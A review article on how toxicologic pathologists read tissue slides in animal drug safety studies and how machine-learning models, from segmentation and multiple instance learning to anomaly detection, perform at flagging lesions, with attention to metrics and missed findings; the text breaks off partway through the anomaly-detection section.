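# AI-assisted reading of tissue slides in drug safety studies: accuracy, workflow and missed lesions

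## How pathologists read slides in a drug safety study

Toxicologic pathologists look for tissue damage from drugs and other chemicals, mostly in laboratory animals. Before a company gives a new drug to people, it doses animals for weeks or months, and a pathologist then examines tissue slides from nearly every organ under a microscope or on a screen. Most of the tissue is healthy. Software developers and drug companies have recently trained machine-learning models to read digital scans of the slides before the pathologist does and mark areas that look abnormal. How much time such a model could save, and which lesions it could cause a pathologist to miss, depends on how pathologists read slides now.

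### From the first dose to the slide

A standard design is the 90-day rat study in the OECD's *Repeated dose 90-day oral toxicity study in rodents* (2018), a test guideline that regulators in many countries accept. The guideline was written for chemicals in general, but drug studies follow much the same plan. A control group gets no test substance, or only the liquid used to deliver it, and at least three other groups get a low, a middle and a high dose. Each group has at least ten males and ten females. The designers choose a high dose that should cause toxicity without death or severe suffering, and a low dose that should cause no harm.

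*A 13-Week Repeated Oral Dose Toxicity Study of ChondroT in Sprague-Dawley Rats*, for example, used 100 rats. Four groups of 20 received 0, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 mg of the test substance per kilogram of body weight each day. The control and high-dose groups each had ten additional rats, which the researchers kept alive for four weeks after the last dose to see whether any damage healed or appeared late. Drug studies can be larger; *IV-EVE*, a 2026 report on an injected drug, used 160 rats across a control group and three dose groups.

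When dosing ends, staff kill the animals and carry out a necropsy, the animal equivalent of an autopsy. *Anatomic Pathology* (Herbert, Malarkey and colleagues, 2023) sets out how laboratories must do this for the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS). Staff examine the animals in random order within a day of the last dose, before organs have time to repair themselves. They inspect every organ in place, weigh some of them, and number each visible lesion so that the pathologist can later match it to a microscopic diagnosis. They then put the tissue in formalin, which stops decay.

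Technicians trim a standard piece from each organ, embed it in paraffin wax, cut a slice a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and mount it on glass. They stain it with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. *Best Practices Guideline* (Crissman, Goodman and colleagues, 2004) advises laboratories to process control and treated tissue in proportional numbers each day. If a laboratory processed all the control tissue on Monday and all the treated tissue on Tuesday, a difference in handling could look like an effect of the drug.

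Mehrvar, Himmel and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Approaches and Applications in Toxicologic Histopathology*, put a standard rodent study at about 60 tissues from each of 80 to 100 animals:

- 60 tissues × 80 animals = 4,800 tissues
- 60 tissues × 100 animals = 6,000 tissues

The number of slides is given only as "thousands", and it may differ from the number of tissues. One slide can hold several small organs, while the nose alone takes three sections. Tissue lists also vary in length, but at 40 tissues per animal, a study of 80 animals would produce 3,200 tissues.

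Many laboratories now scan each glass slide to make a whole-slide image, a high-resolution digital copy of the entire slide that is typically about 100,000 pixels on each side. Staff commonly check a fixed share of the scans, such as 10%, for blur or missing tissue and rescan the bad ones. Remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic sped up the move to scanning, but a laboratory still has to show that its scans are adequate for a regulated study.

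Studies that support an application to a regulator generally have to follow Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a set of quality rules for how a laboratory plans, runs, records and archives its work. GLP requires the pathologist to follow a written protocol, keep records that an inspector can trace to a person and a date, and use computer systems that the laboratory has validated, or shown to work as intended. Mehrvar and colleagues expect the validation requirement to apply to machine-learning models too.

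### The order of reading

Pathologists usually start with the control and high-dose groups, for which the OECD calls for a full microscopic examination of every preserved tissue. If the livers of the high-dose rats show a change that looks like an effect of treatment, the pathologist examines the livers of the middle- and low-dose rats too. Herbert and colleagues call this a read-down, and it continues until the pathologist reaches a dose with no effect. In an 80-rat study with four equal groups, the first pass covers 40 rats, or 2,400 of the 4,800 tissues. The pathologist also reads any lesion visible at necropsy and all tissues from animals that died early, whatever their group. In long studies, NIEHS normally has pathologists read every group in full.

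The read-down saves a great deal of work, but it makes an early mistake more serious. If the pathologist overlooks a kidney lesion in the high-dose group, nobody has a reason to examine the kidney slides from the lower-dose groups.

The pathologist normally knows which animals got the drug when first reading the slides, which can seem odd to people used to blinded clinical trials. In 2011 the European Food Safety Authority recommended blinded slide reading in draft guidance, to reduce bias. Neef, Nikula and colleagues (2012), in *Regulatory forum opinion piece*, argued against blinded reading in general toxicity studies, but accepted that blinding reduces bias in many other kinds of experiment.

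The argument for telling pathologists which group each animal belongs to is that it helps them detect small changes. Healthy tissue varies with the animals' strain, age and diet, so the pathologist uses the control group to learn what is normal in a particular study. A slight thickening or a few extra vacuoles in the treated animals then stand out. Crissman and colleagues warn that a pathologist who reads without group labels may miss such lesions. However, they base the warning on a consensus among toxicologic pathologists and don't report how many lesions readers found and missed with and without labels.

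Knowing which group a slide comes from can also push a reader the other way, towards calling a borderline high-dose slide abnormal. The usual remedy is masked re-reading. Once the first pass has identified a suspect organ, the pathologist can re-read that organ's slides with the group labels hidden to check that the diagnosis and grades hold up. The profession's current advice, set out in *Scientific and Regulatory Policy Committee Best Practices* (Bolon, Francke and colleagues, 2022), is still informed reading by default, with masked reading to confirm target organs (the organs that the drug affects) and the dose at which effects begin. The masked re-read guards mainly against false alarms. It doesn't catch a lesion that the pathologist overlooked in an organ nobody suspects, because that organ's slides are not re-read.

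Peer review, in which a second pathologist checks part of the study, can catch errors in the first reading. It usually happens while the report is still a draft. According to the NIEHS training module *Peer Review in Toxicologic Pathology* (2026), the reviewer generally re-reads all the target organs that the first pathologist identified, all tissues from early deaths, all tumours, and a random selection of other control and dosed animals. If the two pathologists cannot agree on something critical, a panel of experts decides. Otherwise, the first pathologist keeps responsibility for the report and need not accept the reviewer's opinion.

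Only the random selection is likely to reveal a target organ that the first pathologist missed altogether, and it may include too few animals to do so reliably. Suppose a drug damages the adrenal glands of 4 of the 20 high-dose rats, the first pathologist misses all four, and the reviewer takes 2 of the 20 at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one affected rat is 1 − (16/20 × 15/19), or about 37%, and the reviewer would still have to notice the lesion.

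### Names, grades and the comparison between groups

A pathologist records each lesion as a finding, with a name and usually a severity grade. Most names for rodent lesions now come from INHAND, the International Harmonization of Nomenclature and Diagnostic Criteria, a joint project of toxicologic pathology societies in the United States, Europe, Britain and Japan. According to NIEHS's *Global Toxicologic Pathology Training Program*, INHAND's publications cover each rodent organ system and some non-rodent species. INHAND favours descriptive names over diagnoses. If a kidney has a cluster of neutrophils (a kind of white blood cell) but no other sign of inflammation, the pathologist writes "infiltrate, neutrophilic". "Acute nephritis" would imply a disease with a known cause and course, which nobody has established in a dosed rat.

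NIEHS uses four severity grades: minimal, mild, moderate and marked. Other laboratories add a fifth, severe. The grades are often written as numbers, but the numbers only rank severity, so grade 4 is not twice as severe as grade 2 and an average grade means little. Severity is also continuous, so many lesions fall on the border between two grades, and pathologists disagree about them. Even a single pathologist's grading can shift over weeks of reading, which is called diagnostic drift. If a pathologist becomes stricter between the control slides and the high-dose slides, the drift alone can create an apparent drug effect or hide a real one.

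Pathologists don't record every lesion they see. Undosed rats and mice have many small abnormalities, such as clusters of white blood cells in the liver, and Herbert and colleagues allow the pathologist to set a threshold below which such lesions go unrecorded if they are unrelated to treatment. A slide with no recorded finding may therefore still show a small lesion, which matters to anyone who trains or tests a model against old study reports.

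A lesion that also occurs in undosed animals of the same strain and age is a background finding. For example, ageing rats develop progressive cardiomyopathy, with dead muscle cells, inflammatory cells and scarring, and a drug that poisons the heart can produce all of these. A pathologist often cannot tell from a single slide which of the two caused the damage, and has to compare the dosed and undosed groups.

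In an invented example, three of ten control males have minimal cardiomyopathy, while eight of ten high-dose males have the lesion, three of them at a mild grade instead of minimal. Any one of those eight hearts could come from an untreated rat, but as a group they suggest that the drug has made a common lesion more frequent and more severe. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07 for this difference in frequency, which misses the usual cut-off of 0.05. The pathologist would still take the difference seriously, especially if the middle-dose group fell in between, or if heart weights or blood tests also suggested an effect on the heart.

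A difference between groups does not always mean harm. *How important are concurrent vehicle control groups in (sub)chronic non-human primate toxicity*, a study of monkey data, sorted findings into four categories: adverse effects of the drug, harmless effects of the drug, effects of the carrier liquid or the procedure, and incidental findings. Only the adverse drug effects counted towards the safe dose.

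### What a missed lesion or a false alarm costs

The main number from the study is the no observed adverse effect level, or NOAEL. The US drug regulator, FDA, defines it in *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005) as the highest dose that does not significantly increase adverse effects compared with the control group. An effect can count as biologically significant even when it fails a statistical test, as the heart example might. Microscopic lesions are one of the main grounds for setting the NOAEL.

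The FDA then recommends a short calculation for the first trial in healthy volunteers. The company divides the NOAEL by a conversion factor for the species, usually one based on body surface area, to get a human equivalent dose. It does this for each species tested and normally takes the lowest result. It then divides by a safety factor, generally at least 10:

maximum starting dose = NOAEL ÷ (conversion factor × safety factor)

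Suppose a drug damages the liver at 1,000 and 2,000 mg/kg but not at 500. The true NOAEL is 500. If the pathologist recognises the damage at 2,000 but misses the milder form at 1,000, the NOAEL becomes 1,000 and the calculated starting dose doubles. The tenfold safety margin shrinks to fivefold without anyone knowing. If the pathologist misses the liver damage at every dose, the doctors running the trial may also not know to monitor the liver. Results from a more sensitive species can prevent the error from raising the starting dose, since the calculation normally uses the lowest human equivalent dose, but a company cannot count on that.

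Missing a lesion in one animal usually doesn't change a study's conclusion. If all ten rats in a group have an obvious lesion and the pathologist overlooks it in one, the other nine still support the same finding. Errors are more dangerous when a reader repeatedly misses the same faint lesion across animals, or when they occur at the lowest dose that causes lesions, where lesions tend to be few and mild.

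False alarms also cause problems. If the true NOAEL is 1,000 mg/kg but the pathologist blames the drug for a background finding at that dose, the reported NOAEL drops to 500 and the starting dose halves. The trial then needs more steps to reach a useful dose, and the FDA wants starting doses that let a trial reach its aims reasonably quickly. A false alarm at the lowest dose leaves the study with no NOAEL, and the company may have to repeat it with more animals. Some companies would drop the drug. A false mark from a model does less harm than any of this if the pathologist rejects it, because it takes only the time needed to check it.

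### How to score a reader or a model

Researchers score a model by comparing its output with a reference standard, normally the diagnosis of one or more pathologists. A flag is a mark on a slide that the model scores as abnormal, and a cleared slide is one with no flags. The counts below are invented and assume 1,000 slides, of which 50 contain a lesion.

| | Abnormal slides | Normal slides | Total |
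|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Cleared | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal slides that the model flags (here 45/50, or 90%). Specificity is the share of normal slides that it clears (855/950, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged slides that are abnormal (45/140, or 32%). Negative predictive value is the share of cleared slides that are normal (855/860, or 99.4%).

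The 99.4% is high partly because 950 of the 1,000 slides are normal. A program that cleared every slide would have a negative predictive value of 95%. Both predictive values change with the proportion of abnormal slides. If half of the 1,000 slides had lesions and the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity, both would be 90%. Predictive values from a collection rich in lesions therefore do not apply to a real study, where lesions are scarce. They also do not show which lesions the model missed. Missing five unrelated background lesions would not change the study's conclusions, but five mild lesions in one organ of the high-dose group could be the whole drug effect.

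Most models give each slide a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a slide is flagged. The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal slide scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. In the example there are 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.95 would mean that the abnormal slide scores higher in 45,125 of them. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A user of the model still has to pick a threshold, and the AUC is the same whichever one they pick. A lower threshold might catch 49 of the 50 abnormal slides but also flag 380 normal ones, giving the pathologist 429 flagged slides to check instead of 140.

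### How the work differs from diagnosing patients

In a drug safety study, pathologists examine the tissues listed in the protocol, and nearly all of the tissue is normal. *Deep Learning-based Modeling for Preclinical Drug Safety Assessment*, which introduces a model for liver slides, describes the manual work as mostly a tedious review of cases without abnormalities. Hospital pathologists, by contrast, usually receive tissue because a doctor suspects something, and they have to decide what is wrong with one person.

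*Potential Role of Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Toxicologic Pathology* (Rajpoot, Haworth and colleagues, 2026) reports from a meeting of industry pathologists that earlier delays in a study shorten the time for reading slides, because reading comes near the end and the final deadline rarely moves. The participants feared that they could miss subtle findings. The paper does not measure how often this happens, and Histofy, the AI company that hosted the meeting, has an interest in the problem. The account is still plausible, with several thousand tissues to read by a fixed date.

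The range of tissue is also much wider. Safety studies use rats, mice, dogs, monkeys and minipigs, and each species has its own anatomy and background lesions. Mehrvar and colleagues point out that normal tissue has no fixed definition because it varies with age, sex, diet and strain. They also cite a survey of more than 130 articles on deep learning in pathology from 2013 to 2019, nearly all of them about human cancer. Good results on human cancer are weak evidence that a model will work in a rat study. A model for detecting prostate cancer deals with one organ, one species and a disease pathologists have described for generations, whereas a new drug can injure any of some 60 tissues, occasionally in a way no pathologist has seen before.

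## Models trained to recognise known lesions

Developers have mostly started with a short list of lesions in one organ, usually the rat liver. They train models to recognise those lesions in two main ways. In the first, pathologists outline examples on the slide images, and the model learns to reproduce the outlines. In the second, developers give the model whole slides with one label each, such as "necrosis" (dead tissue) or "no lesion", and the model must learn which part of the slide the label refers to. Outlining takes hundreds of hours of pathologists' time. Slide labels already exist in old study reports, but models trained on them detect very small lesions less reliably.

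### Training on outlined lesions

A whole-slide image is too large for a neural network to process at once, so software cuts it into square tiles, often 512 pixels on each side. Pathologists outline the lesions in some tiles and mark some normal tissue. During training, the network gives every pixel a score for each class, such as "lesion" or "normal tissue", and an algorithm adjusts the network until its scores come close to the pathologists' outlines. Engineers call this task segmentation. On a new slide, the software scores each tile, puts the tiles back together and marks the pixels with high lesion scores in a coloured overlay that the pathologist sees on the tissue.

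*Evaluation of the Use of Single- and Multi-Magnification Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kuklyte, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach on five rat organs. The Irish software company Deciphex did the work with the drug company Janssen and a Swiss pathology firm, and two of the co-authors own shares in Deciphex. The heart, lung and brain slides came from Janssen's own studies. The liver and kidney slides came from Open TG-GATEs, a public Japanese collection of slides from rats given drugs and chemicals, most of them already known to damage the liver or kidney. Pathologists reviewed 3,646 slides and annotated 1,342 of them, which took about 650 hours. They annotated only about a dozen tiles on a typical slide.

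The team compared several networks, and the best was a U-Net, which compresses a tile into a set of features and then expands the features into a map of the same size as the tile. Its first half had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. To score the networks, the team counted pixels and calculated an F1 score, which combines two quantities:

precision = lesion pixels marked ÷ all pixels marked

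recall = lesion pixels marked ÷ all lesion pixels

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a lesion covers 10,000 pixels and the network marks 12,000, of which 9,000 are inside the pathologist's outline. Precision (also called positive predictive value) is 0.75, recall (also called sensitivity) is 0.90, and F1 is 0.82. F1 doesn't count normal pixels that the network correctly leaves unmarked, so a network can't get a high F1 just because most of the tissue is normal. The team considered an F1 of 0.7 or more a good result.

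| Organ | Slides annotated | Lesion pixels annotated (millions) | F1 before tuning | Best F1 after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 441 | 103.4 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Kidney | 373 | 24.5 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Lung | 339 | 45.4 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Heart | 155 | 21.1 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Brain | 34 | 2.2 | 0.66 | not tuned |

Tuning included flipping and distorting tiles to create more varied examples, and duplicating tiles from classes with too few of them. In the lung, duplication alone raised the average F1 from 0.55 to 0.76. Kidney results improved further when the network also received a lower-magnification view of the surrounding tissue. According to the team, the kidney has a complicated structure of tubules, filters and blood vessels, so a close-up tile often lacks the context needed to tell normal from abnormal. The team left the brain out of the later experiments because it had only 70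 tiles for evaluation.

These scores are for a single merged "lesion" class, so the network marks abnormal tissue but doesn't identify the type of lesion. When the team trained one network to tell all the heart lesions apart, it detected only 23% of them and often classified the rest as normal tissue. Some types had fewer than ten examples. Merging the types raised the detection rate to 76%, although both figures include tiles used in training.

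The team also trained networks to recognise one type of lesion each. Dead tissue (necrosis) and fatty change in the liver both had F1 scores above 0.97, while dead muscle cells in the heart and clusters of one kind of white blood cell in the lung scored below 0.5. Much of the difference tracked the number of outlined pixels, and lesions with more than about 10 million scored high. Large lesions reach that number with far fewer examples than small ones. The liver set had 13.6 million pixels of necrosis at the main magnification, but fewer than half a million of single-cell necrosis, in which individual cells die among healthy neighbours.

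Detection also depended on how distinct the lesion looked. Mineral deposits in the kidney stain a strong blue-purple, and the network found them well after training on fewer than 0.7 million pixels. It did worse on degenerating kidney tubules, despite training on 5 million pixels. Even a pathologist can find this damage hard to see when it is minimal.

F1 is biased towards large lesions because it counts pixels. If a set of tiles contains one lesion of 100,000 pixels and ten of 100 pixels each, a network that outlines the large one perfectly and misses the other ten gets an F1 of 0.995. In a safety study, the missed lesions could be the early form of the damage at a low dose.

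The test was also easier than real use. The team assigned tiles to the training and test sets at random, so neighbouring tiles from one slide could end up in both. The same pathologists outlined the lesions in both sets, so a network that had learned their outlining habits would score better. Kuklyte and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also scored the network only on the annotated tiles, and it could make many more false marks on the rest of a slide.

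Deciphex has since worked on the Foresight tools with Charles River Laboratories, which runs safety studies for drug companies. The Society of Toxicologic Pathology (STP) published a summary of their rodent brain model, Foresight V2, in the abstract book of its 2025 symposium. The model marks infiltration by inflammatory cells, a common finding in short rat studies. It is another U-Net. The developers trained it on only 244 annotated slides, but these were much more varied than Janssen's brain slides. They came from 20 studies, eight laboratories and two rodent strains, and the laboratories used three scanners. On tiles, the model reached F1 scores of 0.96 for infiltration and 0.99 for haemorrhage, above the developers' target of 0.9.

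The developers also calculated results for slides and whole studies but did not include them in the summary. Those results matter more, because even a very low error rate per tile can add up over a slide. If a normal brain slide has 2,000 tiles and the model wrongly marks one normal tile in 1,000, about 86% of normal slides will have at least one false mark, assuming the errors are independent. A developer can reduce this by requiring several marked tiles before flagging a slide, but the model will then miss some small lesions. In mid-2025, three pathologists were still evaluating whether Foresight V2 was fit for use.

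Other teams have built models for particular diagnoses. *Deep learning-based image-analysis algorithm for classification and quantification of multiple histopathological lesions* (Shimazaki, Deshpande and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of algorithms trained to measure common rat liver lesions. *Application of deep learning convolutional neural networks* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) deals with one type of mouse stomach tumour that pathologists find hard to diagnose. Narrow models like these can be useful once a pathologist knows what to measure. But covering a whole study this way would require many models, because Kuklyte's team had between 20 and 30 kinds of lesion in each of its four main organs, and a standard study has about 60 tissues.

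### Training on one label per slide

Multiple instance learning trains a model from slides and their labels, without outlines of the lesions. A pathologist has usually recorded the labels already. PathAI's *Deep learning as a potential solution to transform preclinical toxicology* says the company chose this method because it considers outlining every abnormal feature impractical at the scale of preclinical studies.

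The software first cuts the tissue into small patches, typically 256 pixels on each side. An average rat liver slide in TG-GATEs is about 55,000 by 34,000 pixels, which gives about 28,000 patches before the software discards the empty background. A network called an encoder then converts each patch into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Patches that look alike should have similar embeddings. The encoder is usually trained beforehand on other images and then left unchanged.

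A smaller network gives each patch a raw attention score. If a slide has n patches and the raw score of patch i is sᵢ, the attention weight of that patch is:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. In standard attention pooling, the model uses them to average the embeddings h₁ to hₙ, and a classifier g converts the average into a score for the slide:

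slide score = g(a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ)

The additive form reverses the order. A classifier f scores every patch separately, and the slide score is the weighted sum of the patch scores:

slide score = a₁f(h₁) + a₂f(h₂) + … + aₙf(hₙ)

In either form, a standard function then converts the slide score into a probability between 0 and 1. If the model gives a probability of 0.2 for necrosis on a slide labelled "necrosis", the training algorithm adjusts the attention network and the classifier to raise the probability. The labels don't include the location of the necrosis. Over thousands of slides, the model learns to give weight to patches with dead cells, which improves its predictions because those patches are common on the slides labelled "necrosis" and rare on the others.

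The patch values can also be shown as a heatmap, a coloured overlay in which the hottest areas have the highest values. With standard attention pooling, the colours usually represent the attention weights. A patch with a high weight had a large influence on the slide score, but it may have lowered the score because it looked clearly normal. The additive form is easier to interpret because aᵢf(hᵢ) is exactly the amount that patch i added to or subtracted from the slide score. A pathologist can therefore see which tissue led the model to classify a slide as abnormal.

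A tiny lesion can contribute very little to the sum. If a slide has 10,000 patches and one of them contains a few dead cells, a simple average gives that patch 0.01% of the total weight. With attention, if the patch has a raw score of 5 and every normal patch has a raw score of 0, it gets 148 times the weight of a normal patch, or 1.5% of the total. If the slide also has a large lesion that covers 500 patches, each with a raw score of 5, the large lesion takes about 88% of the weight and the tiny lesion's share falls to 0.18%.

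Training can make a model more likely to miss a small lesion on a slide that also contains a large one. If the only label is "abnormal", the model can classify the slide correctly from the large lesion, so the slide teaches it very little about the small one. It has to learn the small lesion from slides where that lesion occurs alone, and there may be very few of these. Separate labels for each type of lesion help, but if two lesions often occur together, the model may still learn to treat the obvious one as a sign of both. In a safety study, the large lesion could be a background finding and the small one an effect of the drug. The model would then flag the slide, but its heatmap would highlight the background finding instead of the drug effect.

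Training labels are often wrong or incomplete. Because pathologists don't record every minor lesion, a model trained on old slides labelled "no lesion" can learn to treat such lesions as normal. Kuklyte's team found that the TG-GATEs records did not accurately match the lesions visible on the slides, and had pathologists review and correct the records before training.

### Results for slide-level models

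In *Comparison of an Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning (MIL) With a Visual Transformer* (2025), Funk, Clement and colleagues trained two models on liver slides from 58 rat toxicity studies. They labelled each slide "lesion" or "no lesion" according to the original diagnoses. One model used attention pooling, and the other used a transformer, which also compares patches with one another. They described the AUCs of both as "acceptable to excellent", which in a common statistical convention corresponds to about 0.7 to 0.9. That would be a wide range for a tool meant to exclude normal organs from the pathologist's work. Heatmaps highlighted the expected areas, though the team judged this by eye. They also adapted the attention model to kidney slides, so a developer may not have to start from scratch for each new organ.

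PathAI, a company in Boston, presented two additive models at the same 2025 meeting as Foresight V2. Both predict whether a slide is "remarkable", meaning that it shows an abnormality. *Interpretable predictions of toxicological liver abnormalities through multiple instance learning algorithms* describes the first model, developed with the drug company Merck, and gives necrosis, inflammation and pigment accumulation as examples of abnormalities. PathAI trained this model on 304 of 406 rat liver slides and tested it on the other 102 and on an independent set of 160.

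On the 102 slides from the original collection, the model had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 99%. On the independent slides, sensitivity fell to 78% and specificity to 85%. The independent result is a better guide to how the model would perform in a new study. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 slides were abnormal, the model would miss 11 of them and wrongly flag about 140 normal slides.

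According to the STP abstract, 77% of the false positives were slides from control animals given a carrier liquid known to alter the liver, such as corn oil. The model had probably detected a real tissue change unrelated to the drug. A pathologist would see the same change in the dosed animals, which received the same liquid, and discount it. The model scored each slide alone, with no control group for comparison, so it could not do this.

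PathAI trained its second model on liver and kidney slides from 70 TG-GATEs compounds, using 3,287 slides for training and 877 for testing. The overall AUC was 0.87. On the test set with 16 compounds the model had not trained on, the AUC was 0.81, which means the model would score a normal slide above an abnormal one in roughly one pair out of five. The lower figure is the relevant one for drug development because the compound is always new.

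Charles River and Deciphex used multiple instance learning to recognise foci of cellular alteration, which are small areas of liver cells that stain differently from the cells around them. They are common in rats more than a year old and difficult to diagnose. The team collected 1,180 liver slides from several carcinogenicity studies, 52% of them with foci of one type, and tested the model on 129 other slides, 56% of them with foci. The F1 score was 0.745 with an encoder trained on everyday photographs and 0.816 with a pathology foundation model as the encoder.

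F1 here counts slides instead of pixels, and the high proportion of positive slides inflates the scores. A program that flagged all 129 slides would have a precision of 0.56, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.72. The first version of the model was therefore barely better than flagging everything. The second was clearly better, even though the team replaced only the encoder.

Slides with a particular lesion are much scarcer in most studies, which makes training harder. Zehnder, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic classification in toxicologic pathology using attention-guided weak supervision*, tried to address this by adding a few annotations and guiding the model's attention. In a pilot study on rat livers, they reported a 38% improvement in AUC over an earlier attention method for several types of lesion. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, a relative gain of 38% means that the earlier method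 scored at most about 0.72 on average, even though it was designed for pathology slides.

Some organs need a different way of dividing the tissue. The testis consists of coiled tubules in which sperm develop, and the tubules' cross-sections vary greatly in size. In *Learning Structure-Aware Foundational Representation of Rat Testicular Tubules Using Multiple Instance Learning*, Kshirsagar, Juturu and colleagues (2026) first tried resizing each tubule to fit a standard image. This reduced accuracy considerably, particularly for large tubules, probably because shrinking them blurs the cells. Multiple instance learning worked much better because it can treat a tubule as a set of full-resolution patches, with more patches for a larger tubule. Ordinary attention pooling gives the same result whatever the order of the patches, so it cannot use the arrangement of cells within the tubule. The team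 therefore built TBA-MIL, a model that also receives the position of each patch.

### TRACE and pretraining on rat tissue

The most detailed results come from TRACE, the liver model in *Deep Learning-based Modeling for Preclinical Drug Safety Assessment*, a 2024 preprint led by researchers in Boston and Bern. TRACE is an encoder that its developers pretrained on rat tissue rather than photographs or human tumours. They used about 15 million patches from TG-GATEs, roughly 7 million from the liver and 8 million from the kidney, and no diagnoses.

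The pretraining used two copies of the network, a "student" and a "teacher". The software made two altered versions of each patch by changing its colours, flipping it or zooming in. The teacher received complete versions, while the student received versions with parts hidden. The student had to match the teacher's embedding of the whole patch and predict the teacher's output for the hidden parts, which it could only do by learning which shapes and textures normally occur together. The teacher's settings followed a running average of the student's, and the finished teacher became TRACE, which reduces each patch to 768 numbers.

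To test TRACE, the developers set aside all 4,584 liver slides from 29 of the 157 TG-GATEs studies, each of which tested a different compound. They trained an additive slide model on liver slides from the other 128 studies, with labels for five lesions: necrosis, enlarged liver cells, fatty change, increased cell division and extra bile ducts. The average AUC over the five lesions was 0.969. It was 0.919 when the same slide model was used with an encoder trained on human cancer slides, and 0.888 with an encoder trained on photographs.

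The method of combining the patches also affected accuracy. With TRACE as the encoder, standard attention pooling had an AUC of 0.956, compared with 0.912 for a simple average. The more interpretable heatmap therefore came with no loss of accuracy. In one rat given the antifungal drug griseofulvin, the heatmap highlighted the areas of necrosis even though the training labels had no locations.

However, TRACE was pretrained on kidney patches from all 157 studies, including the 29 test studies, so it had probably already processed tissue from the same rats. The developers also used 10,000 patches from the test set to help choose the pretraining settings. Neither step involved lesion labels, and the effect on the AUC may be small. But a laboratory's staining can make its slides look similar, and the developers had separated the liver studies to stop such similarities from inflating the results.

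The test also covered a narrow range of animals, since every rat in TG-GATEs was a young male of one strain from one supplier. Extra bile ducts appeared on only 41 test slides, from two compounds, so the score for that lesion could have been quite different with two other compounds. TRACE's AUC of 0.969 is not directly comparable with PathAI's 0.81, although both come from TG-GATEs slides. TRACE had to recognise five common lesions, whereas PathAI's model had to decide whether a slide had any significant abnormality.

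TRACE did much worse when it had few examples. In a separate experiment, the developers averaged the patch embeddings on each slide and trained a simple classifier on small, equal numbers of slides with and without a lesion. The average AUC over six lesions was 0.644 with one slide of each kind and about 0.75 with ten, which was 9 percentage points higher than with the encoder trained on human cancer. With 25, the AUC for extra bile ducts, which have a distinctive appearance, reached 0.902, but single-cell necrosis remained difficult to detect. The developers suspect that the classifier learned from more obvious lesions on the same slides. Averaging would also have diluted the signal from a few dead cells among thousands of normal patches.

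For small lesions, the developers went back to annotation. They collected more than 43,000 labelled patches. Some came from outlines that Bayer and the company Aignostics had published, and others were proposed by a slide-level model and then checked by people, which took less work than searching whole slides for examples. After further training on patches from the non-test studies, TRACE had an average AUC of 0.989 for 12 lesions, with the clearest gains for small ones such as single-cell necrosis. The developers compared this version with ten pathologists. The AUC is for individual patches, and false marks can add up over a liver slide, as they can over a brain slide.

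Many lesions are too rare to train a model on. Among the 23,136 liver slides in TG-GATEs, mineral deposits appear on six and giant cell hepatitis on one. The developers tried a different method for lesions that occur with only one compound. They took a single slide with the lesion, averaged its patch embeddings, and ranked the other slides in the same study by how similar their patches were to that average. For an unusual blue staining of liver cells in rats given puromycin aminonucleoside, this gave an AUC of 0.963 over 148 slides. The method could save a pathologist a lot of searching in a large study once the pathologist has found the first slide with the lesion unaided.

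## Models that learn normal tissue and flag departures from it

A new drug may cause a lesion that no training set contains, so a model trained on known lesions has no class for it. If the model's classes are necrosis, fatty change and normal tissue, it has to put the new lesion in one of the three. If it classifies the lesion as normal tissue, the pathologist sees no mark on the slide.

Anomaly detection doesn't require examples of lesions. Developers train a model on normal tissue, which is plentiful even in slides from dosed animals, and use it to score how far new tissue departs from normal. The model marks unusual areas but can't classify them, so the pathologist has to diagnose each one.

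This approach works only if normal tissue looks fairly uniform to the model, or harmless variation will raise false alarms. Lesions also have to look different from the tissue in the training slides, but "normal" slides from old studies contain some small, unrecorded lesions. If a new drug makes one of these lesions more common, the model may give it a low anomaly score on every slide.

### Three ways to score a departure

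All three methods start with an encoder's embedding of a piece of tissue. They differ in how they test whether the embedding is far from normal.

One-class classification draws a boundary around the embeddings of normal tissue. Zingman, Stierstorfer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning image representations for anomaly detection*, used a standard version called a one-class support vector machine. For a tile with embedding x, the score is:

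score = α₁K(x₁, x) + α₂K(x₂, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x) − ρ

K(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the embeddings of normal training tiles. K measures the similarity of two embeddings and equals 1 when they are identical, falling towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the cut-off ρ. A tile that resembles many normal tiles gets a positive score, and the software flags any tile with a negative one. The developer also limits the share of normal training tiles that may fall outside the boundary, in this case to 10%.

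The second method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from the code. After training on normal tissue only, it should rebuild normal tissue well and abnormal tissue badly. If the input is a list of d numbers v₁ to v_d and the rebuilt version is r₁ to r_d, the score is the average squared error:

score = [(v₁ − r₁)² + (v₂ − r₂)² + … + (v_d − r_d)²] ÷ d

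A drawback is that some autoencoders rebuild abnormal tissue almost as well as normal tissue, which gives a lesion a low score.

The third method measures the distance from a new embedding h to the average embedding μ of a known tissue class:

D(h, μ) = √[(h − μ) Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)ᵀ]

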